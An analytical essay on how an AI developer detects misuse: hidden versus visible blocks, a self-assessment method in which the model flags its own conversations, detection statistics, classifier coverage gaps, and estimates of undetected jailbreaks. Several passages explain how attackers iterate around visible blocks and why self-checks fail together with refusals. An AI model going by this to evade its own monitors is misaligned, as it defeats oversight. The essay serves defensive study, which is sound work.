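Hiding blocks can slow an attacker's search because each try reveals less. Suppose an attacker sends 1,000 versions of a request. If the system reports each block, software can identify within minutes which versions passed. If the system instead returns a plausible but weakened answer, the attacker has to check the quality of each one, which would take more than 300 hours at 20 minutes per answer. Hiding blocks helps less when answers are easy to check, as with code that either runs or doesn't. An attacker could also compare the answers with another model's.

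A visible block shows attackers that the classifier caught their request, so the developer has to make the classifier harder to fool. The quickest way is to widen the margin of what it blocks. Leodex expected this change and more blocks on harmless machine learning work as a result.

Secrecy also deprives the developer of information it needs, because users can't complain about a false positive they never notice. Anthropic's low estimate of false positives from the hidden safeguard therefore rested on its own tests, whereas users complained about the visible classifiers within days. Hidden safeguards would also make honest users doubt every disappointing answer, which seems too much harm to accept for slowing an attacker's search.

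### Self-assessment after the conversation

A developer can let a conversation continue and check it afterwards, which keeps the benefit of secrecy without degrading anyone's answer. Anthropic has done this on a large scale since June with a method it calls self-assessment. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the method.

After each of Claude's responses, the system adds a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude then states whether the request might be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a human should review it, whether Claude refused, and why it reached that assessment. The user sees none of this. The assessment takes little extra compute because the model has just processed the conversation and the results are still in memory. Ifeng's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审* (2026), a Chinese news report on the method,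 says it adds under 2% to compute, compared with up to nearly a quarter when a separate model rereads the conversation along with the safety rules.

On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. Ifeng reports that the smallest of four model sizes caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, at the same false positive rate. The models also recognized kinds of misuse that Anthropic had left out of their training. For instance, fraud detection stayed above 80% when the researchers removed all the examples of fraud.

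A false positive rate of 1% would be far too high for blocking. If 1 conversation in 1,000 were harmful, only about 7% of flags would be correct. Anthropic therefore groups flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in one day to its safety team. If errors are independent, an honest customer with 20 conversations in a day has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting three or more flags, while a customer with 20 harmful conversations would almost certainly reach three. Errors won't be independent in practice, since a toxicologist's conversations all look alike, but a person reviews the account before Anthropic acts on it.

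The same method did poorly when used to block attacks in real time. Ifeng reports that it reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because attackers could see which message had triggered the block and try something else. This fits the argument for hidden checks, although the two percentages don't show how many attacks succeeded this way and how many would have fooled the assessment on the first try.

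O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, suggests that a prompt that gets the model to help with something harmful may also lead it to judge the conversation as fine. A small separate classifier is worse at interpreting conversations, but the attacker's persona or cover story hasn't already influenced it. O'Shei expects companies to keep both kinds of check. This makes sense because a model's self-assessment and its refusals are likely to fail together on the prompts that matter most.

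The model first learned to write assessments by imitating those of Claude Mythos Preview. This stage trained it only on the text of the assessments, not on the conversations before them. Reinforcement learning then rewarded accurate assessments, which did not favour answers that escape detection. That would change if Anthropic used the verdicts to reward or penalize the conversations themselves.

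### What the checks found

Anthropic found misuse through self-assessment that its other methods had missed. In one investigation it found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single API customer, which it reported to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. In September self-assessment helped Anthropic find a group that was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to automate scams that begin by winning the victim's trust. Zhang and colleagues also used the findings from self-assessment to improve the other classifiers.

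These cases are good evidence that checking afterwards is worthwhile. They also suggest weaknesses in the earlier layers of protection, since one customer accumulated at least 100,000 violations. The cyber classifiers don't cover child abuse or fraud, so these cases don't show that anyone evaded those classifiers.

Anthropic also keeps all traffic to models as capable as Fable 5 for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, so that it can look for attacks spread over many requests. An attacker who splits a task into harmless-looking pieces might pass every classifier but still stand out when someone examines the pieces together. In almost all cases, this check is no longer possible after 30 days.

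In a September 2026 report, Anthropic described blocked attempts at cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons. WDBO, a US radio station, quotes the company's warning that these are its most notable cases and not typical misuse, so they don't show how common misuse is. In an earlier case, which Anthropic reported in late 2025, suspected state-sponsored attackers used Claude Code to attempt intrusions into roughly 30 organisations, and the model carried out most of the operation before Anthropic disrupted it.

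### Estimating what nobody detected

All these records depend on someone noticing the misuse, and an attacker with a working jailbreak has good reason not to publish it. When Anthropic said on June 30 that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, the public had been able to use the model for about three days.

Having two detectors makes a rough estimate possible. Ecologists use the same method to count fish: they catch and mark some, catch a second batch, and see how many of those have marks. If the first detector finds n₁ cases, the second finds n₂, and m cases appear in both, the estimated total is

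n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose the stronger classifier flags 100 truly harmful conversations, self-assessment flags 90, and 78 are flagged by both. Only the 78% overlap comes from Zhang and colleagues. The estimated total is 100 × 90 / 78, or about 115 harmful conversations. The two detectors together found 112, so both would have missed about 3.

That number is almost certainly too low, because the formula assumes that the detectors miss cases independently. Self-assessment learned from another Claude model's judgements, and both detectors read the same conversation, so a well-disguised request could easily fool both. Such a case would not be counted in n₁, n₂ or m. The 78% has the same limitation, since it measures agreement with a stronger classifier and not the share of all misuse.

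The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in classifier coverage that Anthropic disclosed in one of its own risk reports. From May 2025 to April 2026, the biological weapons classifiers didn't run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access, and most of them could hold open-ended conversations. Many of the outside vendors that vetted them had no screening that could have stopped a dangerous person. Anthropic later scanned the exchanges and found no clear misuse. With the classifiers off, the count of blocked requests from those platforms would have been zero whether or not anyone had asked for anything harmful.

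A developer could get a better estimate by having red-teamers misuse the released model without warning the monitoring team, then measuring how many red-teamers the team finds and how long it takes. This would measure the whole system, including the parts that work only after the conversation ends. It would still cover only attacks the red-teamers could think of.
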